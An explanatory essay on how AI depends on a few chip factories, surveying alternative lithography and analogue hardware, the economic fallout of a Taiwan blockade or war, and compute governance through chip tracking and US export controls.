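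SecureFoundry's founder, Lex Keen, says the machine will "create new customers for large, leading-edge fabs" rather than replace those fabs. Keen expects companies to use it to test a design, then move to a large fab once they have enough orders. Fab2 could also end up bringing customers to large fabs instead of replacing them.

Multi-beam writing has already succeeded on a large scale in making masks for the giant fabs. According to a 2026 keynote summary from Technikum Wien, a university in Vienna, the latest IMS machines have 590,000 beams, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SK Hynix and Micron are among the chipmakers that rely on such tools. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development* describes a 500,000-beam machine from the Japanese company NuFlare that takes ten hours to write a mask. If a fab uses the mask on 10,000 wafers, that is 3.6 seconds of writing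 per wafer. The electron beam's slowness hardly matters when it draws the pattern only once, and this gives a fab with large orders a big advantage over one that writes each chip separately.

Direct writing may reduce dependence on TSMC more for packaging than for processors. The wiring that joins a processor to its memory is much coarser than the wiring inside the processor, and Multibeam's machine can adjust this connecting wiring for each unit to allow for chips that sit slightly out of place. In July, Multibeam (2026) announced a letter of intent from the US Department of Commerce for $140 million in proposed research funding, all for packaging. The money would pay for developing a process, so it would not affect supply soon.

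### X-rays and stamps

Substrate, a San Francisco Bay Area company, came out of secrecy in October 2025 with a plan to print chips with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light and can in principle draw finer patterns. It accelerates electrons almost to the speed of light and sends them between magnets that make them wiggle and give off intense X-rays.

Substrate has released pictures of features 12nm across, printed in a single exposure. Chipmakers sometimes need several exposures to print features of similar size. Patel and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that Substrate's machine would cost about $40 million, a tenth of the price of ASML's most advanced model. Substrate says its wafers will cost 50 per cent less than existing ones. Elsewhere it promises to cut the cost of a wafer tenfold, from $100,000 to $10,000. The two claims are roughly consistent,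 because $100,000 is Substrate's forecast for 2030, and $10,000 is about half the cost of a 3nm wafer today.

SemiAnalysis modelled a 5nm-class process and, using the assumptions most favourable to Substrate, estimated savings of 25 per cent. That would be a large advantage for a foundry but would make little difference to the price of AI hardware. The processor accounts for only 14 per cent of an accelerator's component costs, so a 25 per cent saving would reduce those costs by 3.5 per cent, and the full 50 per cent would reduce them by 7 per cent.

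The machine also has to line up each layer with the one below. Substrate claims an error of no more than 1.6nm. As a rule of thumb, the error should be about a tenth of the feature size, or 1.2nm for a 12nm feature. ASML achieves around 0.9nm even when different machines print successive layers. Patel and colleagues could not tell whether Substrate's figure was for several machines or just one, where a low error is much easier to achieve.

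Printing chips with X-rays has its own difficulties. Each X-ray photon carries more energy than an EUV photon, so the same dose contains fewer photons. At half the EUV wavelength, there would be about half as many, and random variation in the pattern would rise by more than 40 per cent. X-rays can also damage transistors already on the wafer. According to Tom's Hardware, Substrate will also have to develop a suitable film and masks, find a way to mass-produce its mirrors, and show that the machine is fast enough for production. ASML took 12 years, from 2006 to 2018, to get from a demonstration EUV machine to mass production.

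Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, pointed out that IBM had demonstrated something very similar to Substrate's technology in the early 1990s and that the industry chose EUV for practical reasons. Hutcheson thinks Substrate has developed "part of a process step among thousands". Chipmakers have already chosen their machines for the next few years, so the next opening is around 2030. To be ready for it, Substrate would already have to be shipping early production tools.

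A harsher critic, Fox Chapel Research, likened Substrate to a fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Substrate's claims about revolutionary ASML-beating chipmaking technology scrutinized* summarises the firm's objections that the founders have no chipmaking experience, that one founder's earlier product, a sleep tracker, disappointed its buyers, and that the published patterns are basic.

None of this proves fraud. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that their outside contacts all told them the machine was genuine, and that Substrate has exposed wafers with the help of US national laboratories. Their account calls for some caution because SemiAnalysis had worked with Substrate since 2022, although the analysts who assessed the technology had no access to the confidential material. The pictures are probably real, but a sharp pattern on a test wafer is weak evidence about speed, yield or cost, which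 will decide whether the machine is useful in a fab.

Substrate doesn't seem to have shown much more since. In a 2026 article on a Taiwanese financial news site, *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, 莊 still described the 12nm features from the original announcement and cited experts who thought the company needed at least five more years. Patel and colleagues had thought customers might finalise their first designs in 2028 if everything went perfectly.

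Even if Substrate succeeded completely, it would add a useful giant foundry in another country but would not decentralise chip production. The company wants to build its own fabs in the United States rather than sell its machine to other companies, and Tom's Hardware expects even one fab to cost tens of billions of dollars. Cheaper lithography would make a large fab's wafers cheaper, but the fab would still need all its other equipment and enough orders to keep it busy.

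The start-up xLight is developing a light source that would favour large fabs even more. A particle accelerator outside the fab would supply light to as many as 20 of ASML's machines, so a fab with only one or two machines would have little use for it. Dina (2026) reported in *xLight EUV bet* that the company, chaired by former Intel head Pat Gelsinger, was raising $350 million in June. Musk has praised this kind of light source, but Terafab will begin with ordinary ASML equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (2026).

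Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned mask into the soft film like a stamp, so it needs no light source to form the pattern. Canon sells machines that print features of 15nm or less, which is fine enough for many layers of an advanced chip. According to LaPedus, the main weakness is alignment between layers, which has kept the technique in niche uses. In June, the Chinese start-up Prinano said it had made photonic chips, which work with light, on 8-inch wafers at 90 per cent lower cost (Uko, 2026, *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography*). Photonic chips usually have far fewer fine layers than a processor, so they are a much easier test of alignment.

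### Hardware that learns its own quirks

Fab2 and Substrate both want to make chips that are as exact as today's. In the closing part of *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Hinton questioned whether AI needs exact chips. In a digital chip, each signal counts as either 0 or 1, so small differences between transistors don't matter, and every chip of the same type gives the same answer. This exactness takes a lot of extra work. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers in the ordinary way involves 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit multiplications, plus the additions.

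An analogue circuit can do the same job with very little equipment. It represents one number as a voltage and the other as a conductance, which is how easily a component lets current through. The current that flows is the product of the two. If many such components share a wire, their currents add up by themselves:

total current = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + g₃v₃ + …

where each g is a conductance and each v a voltage. A neural network consists mostly of sums like this one, with the conductances as its weights, the numbers it adjusts as it learns. The physics of the circuit does the arithmetic, and uses far less energy than switching thousands of transistors on and off.

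Cheap analogue components vary, however. Suppose each conductance is randomly off by about 10 per cent. A network that learns on one chip can adjust to that chip's errors. But if someone copies its settings to a second chip with different errors, each sum will be off by about 14 per cent of its typical size, because both chips' errors count. Large models have dozens of layers, and the errors build up from one layer to the next.

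Hinton called this kind of computation "mortal". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes the explanation that the learned settings are useful only on one piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". An ordinary program is immortal in this sense because anyone with a copy can run it on another machine.

Mortal hardware also needs a different way of learning. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate description of the computation, which nobody has for a chip full of unknown quirks. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm avoids the backward pass. It trains the network on real and false examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the false ones. These adjustments don't require knowledge of exactly what happens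 in the rest of the chip.

Mortal computation could save a lot of energy. Hinton thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts. The human brain shows that imprecise parts can support intelligence on about 20 watts. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) likewise argues that hardware becomes much more efficient only when its natural physics does the computing, and that the algorithm then has to cope with differences between devices.

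Such hardware could also suit small, imperfect fabs. An ordinary AI processor of 8 square centimetres, made in a beginner's fab with 2 defects per square centimetre, would have 16 defects on average. By the yield formula, its chance of having none is exp(−16), or about one in nine million. A chip that could learn to work around its defects might still be useful, though a defect that cut off the power supply would still ruin it. A company making such chips could give up some of the cleanliness and precision that make a modern fab so expensive.

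The biggest drawback of a mortal network is that its weights can't be copied to another device. AI companies now train a model once and then run it on as many accelerators as they like. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can transfer in under three minutes. Copying also speeds up training, because thousands of accelerators can work on different data and combine what they learn. A mortal network would have to teach each new device through distillation, in which the new device learns to imitate the old one's answers. This is slow, and the copy is only approximate. If a device fails, everything it has learned since it last taught another device is lost.

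Mortal hardware might therefore make more sense in a robot or a toy than in a data centre, where one trained model serves millions of people. The algorithms aren't ready for large models either, since many methods suited to analogue hardware can't yet compete with backpropagation on digital chips, according to the same review. *Mortal Computation*, a 2023 paper, takes the idea further from the data centre and proposes machines that, like living things, compute to keep themselves intact.

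*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the machines of the day. Deep neural networks went unrecognised for decades, largely because researchers had only ordinary processors, which were poor at doing many calculations in parallel. Graphics chips, designed for other purposes, eventually solved the problem. Forward-forward learning may do badly now partly because researchers test it on hardware built for its rival, backpropagation. That possibility justifies building some analogue machines to test such ideas before dismissing them. But the same could be true of any unsuccessful idea, so it doesn't show that analogue machines are likely to win.

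### How large the alternatives have grown

AI data centres in 2026 use digital accelerators, and the best-known alternatives have been much too small to replace them. In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five analogue chips. Some openly released language models have a trillion weights, about 22,000 times as many, and would need roughly 110,000 such chips. IBM's network also wasn't mortal, because the researchers trained it on ordinary computers and then transferred the weights, which works only if the analogue parts are fairly precise.

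Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips are usually digital but imitate the way neurons work, staying inactive until they have a signal to send. Intel's Hala Point, unveiled in 2024, combines 1,152 of them into a system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion connections, and uses at most 2,600 watts. If a connection is roughly comparable to a weight, that is about an eighth the size of a trillion-weight model. The main obstacles are that programmers have found it difficult to get large language models to work well on such machines, and that Intel makes the chips using EUV lithography, so they come from the same kind of giant fab.

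Living neurons can grow without a fab, though the equipment that reads their signals still needs chips. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling the CL1, a $35,000 device with about 800,000 human neurons on an array of electrodes. An earlier version had learned to play the video game *Pong*, but played it poorly. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as the CL1, and nobody knows how to load a language model into living neurons. The cells live for up to six months, and each new batch has to learn everything again.

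## The case that this dependence makes AI fragile

No alternative can yet replace today's accelerators, so AI companies would have little choice but to wait if the supply stopped. The stoppage could be long, because a single missing part halts production and proving that a substitute works in volume production takes months or years. Building a new fab also takes years. Suppliers that look independent may share an earthquake zone, a power grid or a sea route, so one event can stop several of them at once.

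This argument is mainly about the supply of new chips, and so about the growth of AI. Accelerators already in data centres would keep running if the factories stopped.

### How a local failure spreads

The number of accelerators that companies can build depends on whichever part is scarcest:

accelerators = the smallest of (processors, sets of memory, packaging slots)

Suppose there are enough processors and memory to make a million accelerators a year. If the supply of processors falls by 90 per cent, manufacturers can make only 100,000, however much memory is left over.

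Many economists used to think that failures like this hardly mattered to a whole economy, because good luck in one industry would offset bad luck in another. If 100 industries of equal size each vary by about 10 per cent a year, independently of one another, their total varies by only 10 ÷ √100 = 1 per cent.

Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, pointed out that this reasoning ignores what industries buy from each other. If one industry is the only supplier to the other 99, a bad year for it is a bad year for all of them, and adding more customers doesn't change that. Using data on 474 American industries in 1997, they found that the economy was closer to this case than to one with evenly spread connections. Their results imply that dividing an economy with the American pattern of suppliers into 100 times as many industries would make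 its output at most about twice as steady (100^0.15 ≈ 2), rather than ten times as steady, as the earlier reasoning implies.

Indirect suppliers matter too. ASML sells its EUV machines to only a few customers, but they make the advanced chips that everyone else buys. A map of who sells to whom might understate ASML's importance because it would show so few direct customers.

However, the 2012 model describes ordinary economic fluctuations and assumes that firms can make up for a scarce input by using more of the others. If an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs and half of it disappears, output in the model falls by only 0.7 per cent. A real accelerator maker that lost half its processors would lose half its output. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) takes account of such effects and finds that they almost triple the estimated damage from the oil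 shocks of the 1970s. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares Walmart with the entire American electricity industry. Each has sales worth about 3 per cent of GDP, but nobody would expect losing Walmart to do as much harm as losing electricity.

### Slow substitutes and shared hazards

Even a small change of supplier can take a long time. A new chemical may spoil a chip in ways that show up only in the final electrical tests, and an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to reach those tests. Three full trials in a row would take about a year. Engineers can check a single step much faster, but a company that earns billions from a stable process has good reason to wait for the full results.

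Changing foundries is harder. A design for TSMC's process won't work in a Samsung fab until engineers have redone much of the layout and ordered new masks. If no other fab has room, someone has to build one, which takes years.

A second supplier is a good safeguard only if the same event can't stop both. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of a long shutdown in any year. If the causes are unrelated, both will shut down in the same year about once in 2,500 years (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). If the main danger is a power grid that they share, both will shut down together about once in 50 years.

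Chipmakers in East Asia share many vulnerabilities. Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* describes how Taiwan's chip plants cluster in Hsinchu, next to the beaches best suited to an invasion by sea. TSMC uses about 8 per cent of the island's electricity. Taiwan and South Korea both get 30 to 40 per cent of their power from natural gas, which arrives by ship, so the Korean memory makers depend on some of the same fuel shipments as TSMC. Plants further away may also depend on Taiwan. Mickle reported in February 2026 that the first AI chip TSMC's Arizona fab made for Nvidia still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

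### Losing an input and paying more for it

Akimitsu points out that losing a cheap material is worse than paying more for it. Suppose a chemical costs $1 per accelerator, and the accelerator sells for $40,000. If the chemical's price rises a hundredfold, the accelerator costs $99 more to make, about a quarter of 1 per cent of its selling price. If the chemical runs out, the seller loses the $40,000 sale.

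But an input's small share of costs also protects chipmakers while some supply remains, because they can outbid almost anyone for it. The war in Iran tested this in early 2026, when shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped. According to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), the closure cut off about 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70 per cent.

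Epoch AI still expected AI chip production to continue, even if the strait stayed closed for many more months. TSMC's electricity bill was about $3 billion in 2024, which Epoch AI put at under 3 per cent of revenue, so the company could easily afford to pay double. Chipmakers use roughly a quarter of the world's helium, and two-thirds of the supply was still available to the highest bidders. TSMC's rapid sales growth since then fits this forecast.

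The argument holds only while suppliers can deliver. If Taiwan were blockaded, TSMC could offer any price for gas and chemicals and still not get them.

### A blockade of Taiwan, or a war

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled both cases in February and considers an invasion or a total blockade unlikely for now. It expects tensions to rise without a major crisis. A blockade might begin with steps that look less threatening, such as Chinese customs inspections of ships bound for Taiwan. Analysts quoted in Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning* (2026) think inspections and military drills could be enough to scare off insurers and shipping companies.

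In the first week of a full blockade, finished chips would stop leaving Taiwan, though the fabs could probably run for a while on stocks of fuel and materials. Share prices would react much faster. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, and a crash would make it harder to finance new data centres. In a war, the fabs themselves might stop within days. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industry, and China could cut the fabs' power and water with cyberattacks. Bloomberg Economics adds that engineers might be reluctant to work during a siege.

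Manufacturers elsewhere would start to run out of chips within the first month or so. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks to last only weeks. But in a confidential 2022 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which Mickle obtained, the consulting firm McKinsey found that many of the largest American technology companies had enough chips for several months. AI companies probably have less to spare today. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding limit on new computing capacity, and a company that installs every accelerator it can get has none left to store.

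Even a short blockade could interrupt the supply of accelerators for months after it ended. An accelerator takes 23 to 32 weeks to make from a bare wafer. If a three-month blockade stopped the fabs and they lost their half-finished wafers, the first new accelerators would arrive eight to ten months after the blockade began, plus however long the fabs took to restart. If the fabs kept working during the blockade, deliveries could resume almost as soon as it ended.

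Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade of Taiwan would remove 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones in the first year, and that production of phones, cars and other goods that need chips would fall by about the same proportions. In a war, China would also stop exporting chips, and production outside China would fall by 75 per cent for advanced electronics and 65 per cent for other goods that use chips. A blockade would cut the supply of AI accelerators by more than 62 per cent, because nearly all of them go through TSMC's packaging plants, which are mostly in Taiwan.

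The table shows how much economic output might fall in the first year.

| Estimate | Event | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | 6.6% | 11% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
| Vision of Humanity | Blockade | 2.8% ($2.7 trillion) | not given | 7% |
| McKinsey, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | not given | 11% | 16% |

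Vision of Humanity, a peace research website, expects a blockade to shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40 per cent. Bloomberg Economics expects a fall of only 12.5 per cent, but its estimate of the loss to the world is almost twice Vision of Humanity's. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that companies that use Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue, before any wider effects.

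The estimated cost of a war depends on how completely a missing chip stops production. Bloomberg Economics calculates that a war would cost the world more than 15 per cent of its output if every industry that uses chips came to a halt. But a carmaker, for example, might save its remaining chips for its most profitable models, or sell cars without some of their features. The estimates may also be too high because they assume a full year of disruption, which keeps the scenarios comparable. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner than a year. Some of its other simplifications may make the estimates too low. It leaves out the loss of Chinese minerals and magnets, and it warns that a crash in AI shares could be worse than its model allows.

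Estimates of the recovery time differ even more. Bloomberg Economics thinks exports could take months to restart if the fabs survived but had stood idle. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an online forum, cites two estimates for a total loss of Taiwan's production. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and the other is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

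Twenty months looks too short, because TSMC itself needs five to seven years for a new node, even with all its staff and suppliers in place. Fifteen years looks too long for AI chips in particular, because Samsung, Intel and TSMC's Arizona fabs could still make some advanced processors, and AI companies would pay very high prices for them. Packaging would limit production at first, but TSMC has shown that it can expand packaging capacity several-fold in two years. Much would depend on whether TSMC's engineers could leave Taiwan, because their experience is much of what other companies lack.

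### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, acknowledged this danger when it applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission includes a warning about TSMC. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic said that a conflict, blockade, natural disaster or other incident in Taiwan "could severely disrupt the global supply of advanced chips". The effects could last for years, according to the passage translated in UDN's *Anthropic IPO說明書曝光 點出晶片在台生產風險大*. Anthropic also doubts that new fabs outside Taiwan will reduce the risk much "within the foreseeable future".

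The warning is poor evidence that a disruption is likely, because companies that sell shares in the United States have to disclose significant risks, and a long list helps to protect them if investors later sue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's list runs to more than 90 pages and also covers human extinction, lawmaking and competition from its own cloud providers. Past shortages are more informative. TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, which left Anthropic without enough chips when it needed them, and a company in that position has little slack to absorb a larger disruption.

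### Is it a black swan?

Nassim Taleb, a writer and former options trader, popularised the term "black swan" for an event that meets three conditions. It lies outside normal expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to it, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it seem predictable.

A war over Taiwan would certainly have an extreme impact, but it fails the other two conditions. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson told the US Senate that China might threaten Taiwan within six years. Mickle reports that the White House gave chip executives a classified briefing later that year, and that the head of the CIA briefed the chief executives of Apple, Nvidia and AMD in 2023. Focus Taiwan's *Economic impact of Taiwan Strait conflict could exceed WWII's* (2026) reports a public warning from Raymond Greene, the senior American envoy in Taipei.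 When *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance before 2030. The essay described the first figure as a little high. American intelligence agencies reported in 2026 that China had no current plan to invade and no fixed timetable for unification. These people disagreed about the odds, but they all had the event in mind already, which makes it closer to what Taleb calls a "grey swan", a rare disaster that people can see coming.

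According to the same essay, forecasts of AI progress rarely allow for a war over Taiwan that starts for reasons unrelated to AI. But even chip buyers who foresaw such a war had a commercial reason to do little about it. American-made chips cost over 25 per cent more, so a company that switched early would lose ground to its rivals, while one that waited would suffer no more than they did if war came. Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle the attitude was "If we're screwed, everyone else is screwed". Better forecasts wouldn't change that calculation, though subsidies or tariffs might.

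The failure of something hardly anyone has thought about, such as the only factory that makes a chemical used in one step of chipmaking, would fit Taleb's definition better. Gallium was fairly obscure until China began to license exports in 2023, but it is now a familiar worry. Its supply is also easier to replace than its concentration suggests. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times current production. The next such input may be one that AI companies have never heard of, because they mostly deal with their direct suppliers and know little about the companies further up the supply chain.

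Suppose that chipmaking relies on 50 single-source inputs, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of a long failure in any year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10 per cent a year. A failure would be fairly likely over a decade, but nobody could predict which input would fail.

That makes it hard to insure against. An insurer can't easily price a risk that nobody has identified, and a chipmaker can't find a second source for an input it doesn't know is at risk. Once the chipmaker does know, protection can be very cheap. If the $1 chemical keeps in storage, a year's supply for a million accelerators costs $1 million. A chipmaker that doesn't know which input is at risk can cover every possible failure only by stockpiling finished accelerators. A year's supply of those would cost $40 billion and become more outdated every month.

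## The case that it makes AI easier to govern

A government could also regulate AI through the few factories whose loss would stop the supply of AI chips. It could count the chips as they leave, decide who may buy them and forbid some uses. Researchers call this compute governance, where compute means computing power, measured in chips or in the operations they perform.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that dependence on centralised chip factories makes AI easier to govern. Its 19 authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Cambridge and the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagree about which policies would be wise, but they all start from the view that chips are much easier to control than AI's other inputs.

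### Four properties of compute

To build an AI model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues rated each of these, and the trained model itself, on four properties.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
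| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they take up space and power, whereas a new algorithm can be sent by email. Eight of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, the leading model when the paper appeared, draw 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 therefore needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, as well as a building with its own permits and grid connection. Satellites could still miss a data centre built underground or inside another industrial site, and from above, a data centre that trains AI looks much like one that stores photos.

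Excludability means that the owner of something can stop others from using it. Anyone who wants to use a chip must have it or rent it from someone who does, and the owner can disconnect an unwelcome user. While one customer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Data and algorithms lose this protection once somebody publishes them, because they are so easy to copy. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

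Officials can also measure computing power, unlike the talent of a research team, by counting chips and looking up how many operations each performs per second. Even outsiders can make good estimates. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s.

The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three. A regulator needs the cooperation of only a few companies to learn where new chips go, and a buyer those companies turn away has few other suppliers.

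These properties help regulators most during training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, but that a few can run a copy, and copying takes minutes. Regulators therefore have their best chance to intervene before a dangerous model exists. After that, they would have to monitor far smaller computers and could hardly prove that every copy had been deleted.

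### Three uses

Sastry and colleagues want governments to use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud companies could check the identity of their largest customers and report very large training runs. They could often recognise training without reading customers' data. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) point out in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster serving customers has constant internet traffic, while one used for training mostly reads data stored on site.

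Governments can allocate computing power to projects they favour, such as climate research or defences against the misuse of AI. An alliance of governments could also buy a large reserve of computing power and release or withhold it to speed up or slow down AI progress. Export controls are another form of allocation, since they limit which countries can get the chips.

Enforcement could be built into the hardware. Chips could be limited to high-speed connections with only a few others, which would leave them useful for running models but poor for training large ones. A more speculative idea is a digital start switch that works only when several parties approve, like the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person. When the paper appeared, nobody had made a chip with the first feature, and the second was further from being built.

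### From the fab to the training run

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, and describes how these tools could be used together. The proposal sets out what governments would need if they later decided that AI development had become too dangerous, but doesn't call for an immediate halt. Governments would track the production of AI chips, send new ones only to monitored data centres, move existing large clusters there too, and ban training above a set amount of compute.

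The count could start in the fab. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers, each with room for 60 large processors, and 67 per cent of the processors work, giving 402,000 working processors. An inspector who knew only the number of wafers and misjudged the yield by one percentage point would be wrong by 6,000 processors, enough for a useful cluster.

The packaging plant is a better place to count processors, because it handles each working one individually. If every accelerator needs eight stacks of memory, 402,000 of them need about 3.2 million stacks. The memory makers' delivery records would then provide a check on the count that doesn't rely on the foundry's own reports.

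Chips become harder to track once they are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some buyers purchase directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers or from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. Many small resellers operate worldwide. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would record each chip's owner and every later transfer.

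In the data centre, monitors would have to distinguish forbidden training from the running of existing models, which Barnett wants to allow. If rival countries didn't trust the monitoring equipment, they could, as a last resort, turn the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, which would be safe but very expensive.

The limit itself would rest on a simple calculation:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × time

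An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. The table is based on the assumption that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that rate. Its two thresholds come from government rules: 10²⁵ total operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an American executive order of 2023.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
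| 750 | 1 megawatt | about 1 year | 10½ years |
| 20,000 | 26 megawatts | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 128 megawatts | 3 days | 4 weeks |

The European threshold triggers extra duties for developers, and the American one required them to report to the government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither was a ban, but the table shows why a limit on training compute is more practical than it sounds, because anyone who wanted to exceed 10²⁶ operations within a few months would need a cluster that is difficult to hide.

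The number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, however. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, according to Heim and colleagues. A limit low enough to cover a dangerous specialised model of that size would also cover many harmless ones. Better algorithms, and training methods that spread the work over many small sites, would also weaken any fixed limit over time. Barnett's plan therefore restricts some AI research as well, which would be much harder to police than chips.

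### Why new chips are easier to track

Barnett argues that tracking new chips as they are made is much easier than finding chips that have already been sold. Almost all new chips come from a few fabs, while sold chips may have changed hands several times, sometimes without records. States may also refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

The industry's rapid growth helps regulators. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that continues, the total installed will double about as fast, so a registry of only new chips would cover about half of the world's AI computing power after nine months and three-quarters after 18. But a regime that began today would have to find most of the older chips by other means, and by Epoch AI's figures, those already had the computing power of about 22 million H100s at the end of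 2025.

Barnett therefore advises governments to act early, keep the supply chain concentrated, and allow chipmaking equipment to spread only to countries likely to accept future inspections. Barnett also advises them to discourage direct chip sales to small buyers, who could rent from large cloud companies instead. This advice conflicts with wanting more factories in more places in case of a disaster.

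The case for acting early is that some mistakes are hard to reverse. A government can tighten a sales rule in a month, but it can't easily recover chips scattered among thousands of owners. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. That uncertainty can justify caution, but because it could also justify almost any restriction at almost any time, governments would still have to weigh the drawbacks of each one.

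### American export controls

The United States has tried a narrower version of this since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The aim was to hold back a rival, and safety played little part. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, but the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology, which currently include practically every advanced chip.

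The rules have changed direction several times. The US government tightened them in 2023. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them, then relented in July. By January 2026 it had agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, with 25 per cent of the money going to the government, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. A much broader system, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required licences worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

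The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. It mainly targets Chinese companies' renting of restricted chips in other countries' data centres, which had generally been legal. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a company based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. A customer with that much computing power would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule should prevent large training runs even if it misses some customers.

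The new rule also applies to chips already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts serving a restricted customer above the limit, it will need permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also can't avoid asking who a data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to provide information about them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

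Part of the rule applies to fabs and packaging plants, where Barnett's count would start. Since January 2025, American rules have required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the November rule gives them fewer ways to show this. A foundry now needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless their designer is on an approved list or based in a trusted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this will immediately disrupt designers in Israel that lack approval. The US government can evidently give orders to a factory in Taiwan about a customer in a third country, which is strong evidence that concentration gives governments leverage.

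### How many chips got through

*5G CATS* (2026) points out that these controls apply to sales and don't verify where the chips end up. Smugglers have exploited this, mostly by buying through companies in other countries. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Investigators usually pieced such cases together months or years later from shipping and payment records.

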